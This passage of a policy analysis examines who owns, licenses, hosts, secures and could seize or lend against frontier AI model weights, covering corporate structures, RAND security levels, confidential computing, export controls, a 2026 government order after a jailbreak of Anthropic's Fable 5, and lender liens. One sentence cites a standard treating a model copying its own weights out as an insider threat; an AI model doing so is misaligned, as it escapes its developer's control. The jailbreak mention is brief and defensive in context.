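Both also omit several other October terms. Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with others, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, the models had to stay within computing limits well above the size of the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI came "with appropriate safety guardrails", which neither company defined. OpenAI's consumer hardware was outside the licence, and OpenAI could publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria. The computing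 limits probably need new wording if nobody will declare AGI. The omission of the guardrails is more worrying, because they were the only safety condition that Microsoft mentioned for its own use of the models, and they too depended on AGI.

### If OpenAI were sold or failed

Neither announcement covers what happens if OpenAI is sold or fails, so Microsoft's position would then depend on general law and on contract terms the companies have not described.

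If a rival bought all the shares in OpenAI Group, Microsoft's licence would normally continue, unless the agreement ends it on a change of control. The rival might pay over a trillion dollars while Microsoft kept selling the same models until the end of 2032. Microsoft would also have a say in the sale as a large shareholder, but its licence alone would not necessarily let it block the deal.

The rival might instead buy only the weights. It would then have trouble accusing Microsoft of stealing a trade secret, because Microsoft got the weights with the owner's permission, and the rival would presumably have known about the licence when it bid. But unless the rival also took over OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, it would have no duty to supply new models, and the models Microsoft had licensed would become outdated.

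If OpenAI went bankrupt, Microsoft would probably be best placed to keep its models running. It has the data centres and, under the October terms, rights to the weights and the code that runs them. US bankruptcy law also gives licensees of trade secrets some protection when a bankrupt owner stops performing the contract. Microsoft couldn't sell the weights because it doesn't own them. It would also lack OpenAI's researchers unless it hired them, and the end of research transfers would make it harder to train successor models.

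OpenAI might also owe Microsoft a lot of money. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on accounts made public through the press, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. If OpenAI stopped paying its bills, Microsoft would be its host, licensee, shareholder and creditor at once, and its interests in these roles could conflict. As a creditor, Microsoft would want the weights to sell for a high price, but its licence would lower what other bidders would pay.

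It is less clear that Microsoft would have OpenAI's safety assets. The licence might cover a misuse classifier in ChatGPT as part of a product, but red-team records and evaluation sets are not obviously models or products. Microsoft has its own safety staff and tools, but it might have to repeat tests that OpenAI had already done. If the guardrail condition survived the April amendment, the bankrupt company or its buyer would hold the right to enforce it, and neither would have much reason to pay for a lawsuit about safety.

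### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a research division of Google, which is owned by Alphabet. Google formed the division in 2023 by merging Google Brain with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. The London company still exists, and its UK accounts have described its income as payment for research services to the rest of the group. The customer normally owns the results under such a contract, so Google LLC, the main American operating company, probably owns Gemini's weights. This is a guess based on common practice, and the group may have arranged ownership differently for tax or other reasons.

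Google designs its own AI chips and runs Gemini in its own data centres, so it depends on outside hosts much less than Anthropic does. Apple may be an important licensee. In January 2026 Apple and Google jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's AI models would be based on Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private cloud. This suggests that Apple has weights derived from Gemini on its own machines, though the companies did not say who owns those weights.

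The evidence is better for Meta's published Llama models, because a licence has to name the party that grants it. The Llama 3 licence refers to Meta's ownership of the models and defines "Meta" as Meta Platforms Ireland Limited for users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbours), and as Meta Platforms, Inc. for users elsewhere. The Irish company must therefore have some rights in the weights, either as a co-owner or, as seems more likely, under a licence from its American parent.

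Anyone who accepts the Llama terms gets a licence and can host a copy, except that businesses with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission. So many companies therefore have rights to Llama that Meta could not list them all. The licence gives outsiders no rights to weights Meta has not published, and does not settle which Meta company owns those weights.

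### xAI

xAI is now part of a rocket company. It acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp. in February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Elon Musk controlled all three.

MLex (2026), summarising SpaceX's first public filing, calls xAI a subsidiary. This suggests that xAI kept its separate legal existence after the sale and that X.AI Holdings, or a company below it, still owns the weights of the Grok models. But SpaceX could have moved the weights since. A reference to "our models" in its filing would not show whether they belonged to the parent, xAI or the social network, because SpaceX defines "we" and "our" to mean the parent and all its consolidated subsidiaries, unless the context requires otherwise.

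SpaceX trains and runs Grok on its own infrastructure, according to ChainCatcher. It also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so its data centers may well hold the weights of two competing developers. Microsoft also serves competing developers. It announced in May 2025 that it would host Grok 3 on Azure, where it already ran OpenAI's models, and it now supplies Anthropic too. A developer that wants to keep its weights away from competitors has few large hosting providers to choose from.

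xAI has also published the weights of some older models, starting with Grok-1 in March 2024. Anyone may use those under their licences, whatever happens to the current ones.

### Corporate structure and the number of companies with rights

Anthropic has the simplest arrangement of the five developers. One company probably owns the weights, no outside company has announced a right to use them for its own purposes, and nearly all the complications involve hosting.

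In a conglomerate, many more companies may have rights to the weights, but most of them belong to the conglomerate. Google puts Gemini into many of its products, and X offers Grok to its users. Each company that does this needs permission from the company that owns the weights, even if that permission is unwritten. Unwritten permissions cause little trouble while the companies share a parent, but they could cause a lot if the parent sold one of them.

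OpenAI has the most complicated arrangement, but the foundation at the top has little to do with that. Microsoft got its rights through a deal over money and computing power, and Anthropic could sign the same kind of contract and remain a single company. A developer's deals with cloud providers are therefore a better guide to how many companies can use its weights than its organisation chart is.

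| Developer | Owner of the weights | Others with a licence | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably Anthropic, PBC | Google and Amazon may resell Claude; no announced licence to use the weights for other purposes | Possible hosts include Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC or a company below it; unconfirmed | Microsoft, non-exclusive, through 2032 | Microsoft, and since April 2026 any other cloud OpenAI chooses |
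| Google | Probably Google LLC | Apple, on terms the companies have not fully disclosed | Google; probably Apple for models based on Gemini |
| Meta | Probably Meta Platforms, Inc. for Llama; unconfirmed for unpublished models | Meta's Irish subsidiary and anyone who accepts the Llama licence | Meta; for Llama, anyone with a copy |
| xAI | Probably X.AI Holdings Corp. or a company below it | Anyone, for the older models it has published | SpaceX; Microsoft for Grok 3 |

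## Does it matter where copies of the weights are kept?

Location matters in two ways. A thief needs only one badly guarded copy, so every extra place that holds the weights makes theft easier. The government of the country where a copy is kept can also seize the machines, give orders to the companies that run them, or forbid the developer to send the weights elsewhere. Who legally owns the weights makes no difference to a thief, but it can matter to a government.

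### Each copy is another way in

RAND pointed out in 2024 that however well a developer guards its own copy of the weights, a thief can still steal them from a less secure copy elsewhere. The two leaks that RAND counted fit this pattern, since neither seems to have required breaking into the developer's own network. Meta had shared its 2023 model with outside researchers before the file appeared on a public forum, and Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer.

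The risk grows with the number of sites that hold a copy. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of losing its copy in a given year, and that the sites fail independently. With six sites, the chance that at least one loses its copy is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Anthropic has contracts with six companies that might host Claude. The 2% is invented and real sites differ a lot, so one careless host could add more risk than all the others together.

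Storing weights with a host involves many people, including system administrators, repair technicians, guards and equipment suppliers, while storing them with an affiliate involves its employees, contractors and laptops. Anyone who can read the weights might copy them for money or under threat, or have their password stolen by someone who will. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a developer's internal use of AI models can make insider threats worse. A model might also try to copy its own weights out of the building, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat as another kind of insider threat.

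The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Fewer people need direct access if researchers use an interface that lets them run experiments on the model but not copy the weights. For example, a thousand people could use the model this way with only twenty able to read the weights.

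### Separate companies and separate systems

Suppose the fictional Harrow Group signs a document that transfers its weights to its subsidiary, Harrow Models. This changes who would sue if the weights were stolen, but doesn't make them harder to steal. The file stays on the same disk in Dunmore's data centre, and the same engineers have the same passwords, reset by the same IT department. An attacker who takes over the group's system for staff accounts can log in as an administrator of Harrow Models.

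To make it harder, Harrow would have to separate three things:

- Staff. Harrow Models needs its own administrators, and nobody at Harrow Labs, the sister company that sells access to the model, should be able to order them to skip a check.
- Networks. The machines that hold the weights should accept only a few kinds of request from the rest of the group, and "send me the file" should not be one of them.
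- Keys. No one outside Harrow Models should be able to decrypt the weights, and no one inside it should be able to do so alone.

With all three in place, an attacker who controlled Harrow Labs could query the model but not copy it. Harrow could get the same protection by creating a separate department instead of a new company. A separate company makes it easier to see who works for whom, and its contracts help to show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. But a subsidiary with a small budget may protect the weights less well than its parent did, and if both keep a copy, attackers have one more place to steal the weights from.

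Harrow Group's power to replace the subsidiary's directors is also a weakness, because the group can appoint directors who will release the file. RAND's measures against state attackers include vetting investors and other people in positions of influence, which implies that an attacker could gain access through ownership.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its levels on interviews with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

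| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
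| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage; eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

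The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose advisers include security staff from several developers, wants developers to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for several years with up to $1 billion. Systems that handle the weights directly would be kept in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection. Data could leave an enclave only at a physically limited rate, and staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted disks.

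The speed limit works because the weights are much larger than the answers a model produces. Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take about 144 days to send out at one megabit per second. But a site that writes a million tokens a second, at roughly four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second for its answers alone, and at that speed the whole file could be sent out in four and a half days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are very useful or both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The limits look much more useful for a research site than for one that serves millions of customers.

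### What level have developers reached?

Developers seldom claim outright to meet a particular RAND security level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard meant to protect mainly against criminals and other attackers without state backing. The standard did not cover some sophisticated insiders, which makes it slightly weaker than RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but outsiders cannot tell from a recommendation which protections Google has put in place.

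Thiergart (2025) gives the most direct estimate. In *Security*, a talk from May of that year, she guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be doing some SL4 work, and that some were much further behind. She also said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, which SL2 forbids. Thiergart works with these companies, so she probably knows more than most outsiders, but she stressed that none of this was public.

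Later assessments are no more precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varied across the industry and might not stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers had committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for measurable security thresholds because it had promised only to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states. Outsiders could not easily check whether the company had kept that promise.

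The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, since thefts can go unnoticed or unannounced. The report also mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Breaching email is not the same as stealing weights, but Microsoft holds copies of OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's security depends partly on Microsoft's.

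### What a cloud partner can see

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. If Harrow Models encrypts its weights before sending them to Dunmore and keeps the key, Dunmore cannot use the file. This works well for storage, but a chip cannot normally run a model on scrambled numbers at a practical speed, so someone has to decrypt the weights on Dunmore's machines whenever customers use the model. On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough access can then read the weights from memory.

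Confidential computing tries to close this gap. It uses chips with a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read. In a typical design:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. The chip measures the software loaded into its protected area and signs a report of the result.
3. Harrow Models checks the signature, and checks that the software is a version it has approved.
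4. If both are right, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that protected area can open.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and encrypts anything that leaves.

If all of this works, Dunmore can see how large the encrypted file is, which machines are busy, how much power they use and how much data goes in and out. It cannot read the weights, or the customers' questions if those are also encrypted all the way to the chip. Confidential computing protects secrecy, but the developer still depends on Dunmore for everything else, and Dunmore can turn off the machines or delete the file.

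RAND's experts strongly favoured trusted execution environments in 2024 but thought they were not ready for large-scale use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection depends on the server's main processor, and the makers of commercial systems do not claim to stop physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to get data out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes special hardware for holding weights, partly because trusted execution environments may be too weak for the most sensitive government uses.

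A cloud company that resells a model may have much more access to it than one that only rents out machines. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, the service through which it sells other companies' models, Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot enter. This keeps customers' questions private from the developer, but the developer also cannot watch for misuse there unless Amazon passes on the information, and it relies on Amazon to guard the copy.

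### When moving or showing weights is an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian technology with possible military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, an export need not involve a sale or a foreign customer. If Harrow Models sends its weights from California to a London subsidiary of the same parent company, it has exported them.

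Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can also count as an export. The regulations call this a deemed export and treat it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. US citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees do not count as foreign persons. If a French engineer on a work visa opens the weights file in San Francisco, that may therefore be an export to France.

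Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination, the recipient and the use. Most exports of ordinary commercial software don't need one. So a company may lawfully send weights to London without asking for permission, until the government puts those weights on a control list or writes to the company to say they need a licence.

Sending an unclassified file abroad is not an export under the regulations if the sender encrypts it from end to end to a set standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Harrow could keep a backup encrypted this way in Norway, and its key in California, without exporting the weights. If it then sent the key to Norway to run the model, it would probably be exporting them.

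A chatbot's customers use a model without receiving its weights. In advice going back to 2009, the Commerce Department generally treated access to cloud computing as a service, not as an export of the software behind it, but in June 2026 it took a much broader view.

### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the first US export controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified them by citing the risk that advanced models would help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created a category for weights, 4E091, which covered any unpublished model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations.

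According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a company would in principle need a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. But the rule exempted many transfers by companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. BIS would normally refuse licences for recipients based elsewhere.

The exemption depended on the recipient's ultimate parent. Harrow's subsidiary in Singapore could have received the weights under the exemption because its parent was American, although Singapore was not on the list. An independent Singaporean company would probably have been refused. If a Gulf investment fund had bought Harrow Group, the Singapore subsidiary would have lost the exemption for new weights, though foreign-investment review might have stopped the purchase first. No exemption covered subsidiaries in China or other countries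 under a US arms embargo.

Under the rule, a company based in the United States or an allied country needed no licence to show the weights to its "permanent regular employees", whatever their nationality, though this wording left it unclear whether contractors were included. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad with export-controlled American chips. Cloud companies were supposed to be suspicious of customers with parent companies outside the listed countries, because a US subsidiary might train a model on rented machines and send it to its parent.

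Published weights were exempt, as were unpublished models trained with less computing than the most advanced published one. The threshold would therefore have risen each time someone published a larger model. There is little point in guarding a model if a comparable one is free to download. But this exemption would also have let foreign developers loosen American controls by publishing their own models.

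Companies never had to comply. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The law firm Steptoe reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

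However, the announcement did not repeal the rule. GAO, Congress's audit office, later found that Commerce had only started the repeal process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also decided that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. Commerce submitted a replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The control on weights therefore remained in the regulations, although the government had said it would not enforce it.

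### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic had given it to far fewer customers. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, based on a copy of the letter, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

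Anthropic understood the order to cover all use by foreign nationals, including those it employs. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company turned off both models for every customer that night. Its other models stayed available. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of each user, including people who reached the models through another company's software.

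Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the government was trying to address the risk. After talks, Commerce let Anthropic release Mythos to selected organisations in late June. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Neither side explained what had changed in Fable.

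Commerce probably used an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something other companies may do freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* traces this power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and notes that Commerce has often used it to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. According to Bloomberg, the letter cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Commerce did not need to publish a rule or invite comments, so it could act within hours.

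Critics objected to the order's breadth, secrecy and legal theory. Just Security called its breadth unprecedented and asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether laws on the transfer of technology could apply to people who only use a model. Commerce ended the order before any court ruled on that question, and it could send a similar letter to another developer.

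Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

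The government had a stronger case for acting than for issuing an order based on nationality. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that broadly defeated Fable's safeguards, and no ordinary US law gave officials a quick way to respond. But an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, so the order, though sensible as export control, made very little sense as a remedy for a faulty safeguard.

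Putting the weights in a separate US company would not have avoided the order, because the order applied to the models and their users. A company with a self-contained team of US citizens and permanent residents could at least have kept working on Fable internally, but few developers could easily form such a team. Thiergart said in 2025 that a very high proportion of the industry's technical staff were not US citizens and that companies could not replace some of those in critical positions.

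### What a host country can compel

In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle were to operate it. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. To serve customers from the site, OpenAI has to put a model's weights there.

Like almost any state, the United Arab Emirates can search buildings on its territory, seize machines and order local companies to hand over what they have. It can also cut off the site's electricity or internet connection and pressure employees who live in the country. It may not always need a formal order, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

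The state's access to the weights would depend mostly on who can obtain the encryption keys. If OpenAI keeps them in the United States and uses confidential computing, G42 has nothing useful to hand over, and seized disks hold only encrypted data. The memory of a running machine is a better target, but the weights disappear from it soon after the power goes off. A government with months of undisturbed access to the hardware might still succeed, and vendors of commercial confidential computing do not claim to stop that kind of physical attack. If local staff can obtain the keys, a court order or a threat may be enough to make them hand over the weights.

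Operating through a separate local company gives a developer some protection from legal demands. A court in Abu Dhabi can give orders to a local subsidiary, but it would struggle to enforce an order against the parent company in San Francisco. The developer should therefore make sure that the subsidiary can neither decrypt the weights itself nor routinely get the key from headquarters, because a judge may order it to ask for the key.

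Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is in another country. OpenAI and Oracle could therefore face demands from two governments over the same machines, and obeying one might mean breaking the other's law. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI could probably have sent weights to its own subsidiary in Abu Dhabi, but G42 would probably have been refused them because the Emirates were not on the list of allies.

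### Data embassies

Some governments hope to use treaties to reassure foreign owners of data. Estonia has kept copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017. Luxembourg promised not to enter the premises without permission, and exempted them from search, requisition and seizure for debts. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would apply a similar idea to AI by letting data centres in the kingdom, including some that serve private companies, operate under another country's law.

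A data embassy for weights would help most against open legal demands. The host country's police could not enter with an ordinary warrant. A host that wants to earn money from data centres would also be reluctant to break the treaty, because doing so would damage its relations with the developer's home country and scare away other customers.

The treaty would do much less against theft. A host government that wanted the weights would try to copy them secretly. It still controls the land, the power supply and the cables, and probably knows the people who work there. Once it has a copy, the home country can protest or retaliate but cannot make the weights secret again. The treaty therefore supplements encryption and foreign-held keys but cannot replace them.

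Estonia's arrangement also suits a company poorly. Estonia was protecting its own public records, whereas a private developer has lenders, customers and perhaps victims with claims against it. If its weights were immune from seizure, the developer could keep its most valuable asset from people it owed money. A sensible treaty would block secret government demands but let ordinary courts act, and it would have to specify which country's courts had jurisdiction. Under such a treaty, the developer's home government could still impose export controls, and the developer could still change its mind about how to use the model.

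### Fewer copies or more resilience

A developer with a single copy could lose its model to a fire, a saboteur or a mistaken command. If all its copies are with one host, a dispute or a power failure could take the model offline everywhere. Using several hosts in different countries reduces these risks and gives the developer more computing power and faster service for distant customers. But each added host increases the risk of theft, and a host in a new country could expose the developer to demands from that country's government.

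The choice is easier for backups than for copies in use. An encrypted backup can be kept on a disconnected disk, with its key stored elsewhere. Harrow Models could divide the key among five officers so that any three could rebuild it. A thief who stole one officer's share could not open the backup, and the company still could if one officer died. Two or three such backups would cost little and add little risk of theft. RAND's SL5 measures go further and rule out any spare way to recover a key, so a developer who lost the key would permanently lose that copy.

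Copies in use need their keys nearby, so they carry most of the risk, but reducing their number has a commercial cost. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their single-building enclaves might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites, at least with current methods. The year before, Thiergart had asked whether a developer at SL5 could keep serving customers at all. A developer could keep its newest and most dangerous model in one or two well-guarded places and send older models to many hosts. If the newest model then became unavailable, customers could still use the older ones, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 when Opus 4.8 kept running.

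## Can lenders take the weights?

A lender can take the weights if the company that owns them pledges them as collateral for a loan and then defaults. Selling them is harder, because a buyer needs much more than the file. A lender without a lien can only claim money, and how much it recovers depends on which company in the group owes the debt and which owns the weights. So far, lenders to AI developers have mostly preferred to lend against chips.

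### How a lender gets a lien

In the United States, Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted with small variations, governs liens on almost everything except land. *Lending and Taking Security in the United States* (Ridley and Silnicki, 2025) lists three conditions for a lien to bind the borrower, which lawyers call attachment. The lender must give something of value, usually the loan. The borrower must have rights in the asset and must enter into an agreement that describes it.

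The rule that a company can pledge only assets it has rights in matters most in a corporate group. In the invented Harrow group, Harrow Models can pledge the weights because it owns them. Harrow Labs has only a licence, so it can pledge the licence at most. Harrow Group can pledge its shares in Harrow Models. A bank that takes a lien on all of Harrow Group's intellectual property therefore gets no lien on the weights.

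The agreement does not have to describe the weights in detail. Article 9 has a catch-all category, "general intangibles", which includes all intellectual property. A lien on "all general intangibles" is specific enough, unlike one on "all assets". Software belongs in the same category, according to an official comment in a bill text from the Maine Legislature. The weights are therefore general intangibles whether a court sees them as a trade secret or a kind of program, so a lender can ignore most of the argument about what they are.

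The lender's next step is perfection, which makes the lien effective against other creditors. It files a short public notice, called a financing statement, in the state where the borrower is organised, wherever the weights are stored. Under Delaware Code's *Secured Transactions*, a lender to a Delaware company such as Anthropic, PBC files with Delaware's Secretary of State. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) identifies it as a Texas corporation, so a lien on its own assets would need a filing in Texas. If a London company owned the weights, the lender would normally register its claim at Companies House, the UK company registry, within 21 days.

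The public notice, unlike the private agreement, may simply say "all assets". This protects the secret, but someone who searches the register cannot tell whether a developer has pledged its weights, because the private agreement may leave them out.

Registered copyrights are an exception, because federal law overrides the state system and the lender has to file with the US Copyright Office. Weights probably have no copyright, so the state filing should be enough. The exception is more likely to matter for the code that runs the model, if the developer has registered it. Ridley and Silnicki say most lawyers think a state filing also works for unregistered copyrights, although the law is not settled. A cautious lender would make the developer promise to notify the lender before registering a copyright.

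A lien can also cover property the borrower does not have yet. If Harrow Models pledges all its general intangibles in 2026, the lien attaches to its 2027 model as soon as the company has rights in it. The same wording would cover safety assets such as red-team records, evaluation sets and misuse classifiers, which a lien on "model weights" alone would leave with the borrower.

### What a lender could actually sell

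After a default, Article 9 lets the lender sell the collateral without first going to court, as long as it gives notice and conducts the sale in a commercially reasonable way. If the sale is public, the lender can also bid. Kalnit and Smith, in *When It Rains, It Pours*, warn lenders that the borrower's rights in an asset are different from what the lender can deliver. The buyer of a patent may want only the rights, but rights to a secret file, such as model weights, are worth little without the file.

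A lender may collect its collateral only if it does so without a breach of the peace, so it cannot force its way into Dunmore's data centre. If Harrow Models refuses to cooperate, the lender needs a court order. Harrow Models could also file for bankruptcy, which would stop the sale at least for a time.

Even a cooperative borrower may be unable to hand over a working model. Kalnit and Smith consider software one of the hardest assets to preserve for a sale, because the developers who maintain it often hold all the documentation and may leave. They describe a bankrupt fitness brand that owned its main domain name but lacked the login. Its trustee had to start dispute proceedings to discover that a former employee had it. Harrow Models could create a worse version of this problem because it has split the key to its encrypted backup among five officers. If three of them quit and refused to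 help, the other two could not open the backup.

Kalnit and Smith recommend escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the source code and gives it to the lender after a default. Lenders could ask for the same arrangement for weights. But that would create another copy that could be stolen, and if someone else held its encryption key, the lender would also depend on that party.

Weights have several other drawbacks as collateral:

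- They are secret. Bidders will want to test the model, and the lender should let them do so only through an API. If the file leaks during the sale, the lender may destroy the trade secret it is trying to sell.
- They age quickly. If the computing needed to match a given model kept halving about every eight months, then by the end of a five-year loan someone could match the pledged model with less than 1% of the original computing.
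- They need people and chips. A buyer without a large cluster cannot run the model, and one without researchers cannot improve it.
- Some buyers may be off limits. After the government's order against Fable 5, a lender could not assume that it may sell a frontier model to a foreign bidder.
- Other companies may already have rights. A lender that sold OpenAI's weights, for example, would have to find a buyer willing to compete with Microsoft, which has a licence through 2032.

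A lien on future models helps the lender avoid being left with an outdated model only while the borrower is still training new ones. A company close to default has probably cut its training budget, so the lender may end up with a model that is already a generation old.

A better option for lenders is a lien on the shares of the company that owns the weights. If Harrow Group pledges its shares in Harrow Models and defaults, the lender can sell them, and the buyer gets a company that still has its file, keys, contracts and staff. Ridley and Silnicki report that lenders commonly take liens on shares, and that a lender holding endorsed share certificates ranks ahead of one that has only filed a notice. But Harrow Models also keeps its debts, which the buyer has to deal with. Selling the shares is also better for safety, because the company that made the safety promises still exists and probably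 still has the safety assets.

Lenders can also influence a developer long before it defaults. The National Law Review's *Lenders Beware* (2026) suggests that lenders consider requiring borrowers to maintain reasonable AI governance and risk management, and to state that they know of no misuse of their models. A developer that breached either term could be in default. However, lenders want repayment, so a bank may well waive the breach for a fee. Its ultimate threat is to sell the weights to the highest bidder, which might make the model less safe.

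### Who gets paid: the ModelCo example

Suppose a parent company owes banks $4 billion. Its subsidiary, ModelCo, owns weights that would sell for $3 billion and owes suppliers $1 billion. Neither company has anything else of value, and both have stopped paying their debts.

If ModelCo has promised the banks nothing, its suppliers are first paid their $1 billion in full. The remaining $2 billion goes to the parent, ModelCo's only shareholder, and the banks then take it, recovering 50 cents on the dollar. Lawyers call this structural subordination. Even if the banks' loan agreement calls their debt "senior", they rank behind ModelCo's suppliers for anything ModelCo owns.

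Banks know this and usually ask for guarantees. Ridley and Silnicki note that in US corporate loans some or all of the borrower's subsidiaries typically guarantee the debt. If ModelCo has guaranteed the loan and pledged the weights, the banks take all $3 billion and the suppliers get nothing. If ModelCo has guaranteed the loan but not pledged the weights, the banks and the suppliers have $5 billion of equally ranked claims on $3 billion, so each gets 60 cents on the dollar.

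Suppose instead that a separate company borrowed to buy chips for the group, and ModelCo guaranteed to cover any shortfall if the chips sold for less than the debt. Chip prices fall, and the shortfall is $3 billion. The chip company's lenders and the suppliers now have $4 billion of claims on ModelCo's $3 billion, so each gets 75 cents on the dollar and nothing is left for the parent's banks.

| What ModelCo has promised | Parent's banks get | Suppliers get | Chip lenders get from ModelCo |
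|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2 billion | $1 billion | No claim |
| An unsecured guarantee of the bank loan | $2.4 billion | $600 million | No claim |
| A guarantee of the bank loan and a lien on the weights | $3 billion | Nothing | No claim |
| An unsecured guarantee of the chip company's shortfall | Nothing | $750 million | $2.25 billion |

The weights are worth the same in every row. A parent that puts its weights into a subsidiary to protect them from its banks can lose that protection if the subsidiary gives a single guarantee, which may be in a chip lease that few people outside the finance department have read. To find out who could end up with the weights, a safety team should therefore ask for a list of everything the subsidiary has guaranteed.

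### Moving the weights away from lenders

A lien normally stays on an asset when the borrower transfers it. But Ridley and Silnicki explain that loan agreements usually release the lien if the agreement permits the transfer. They also describe transactions in which a borrower uses gaps in its loan agreement to move valuable assets into a company that has not guaranteed the debt. That company then borrows against the assets.

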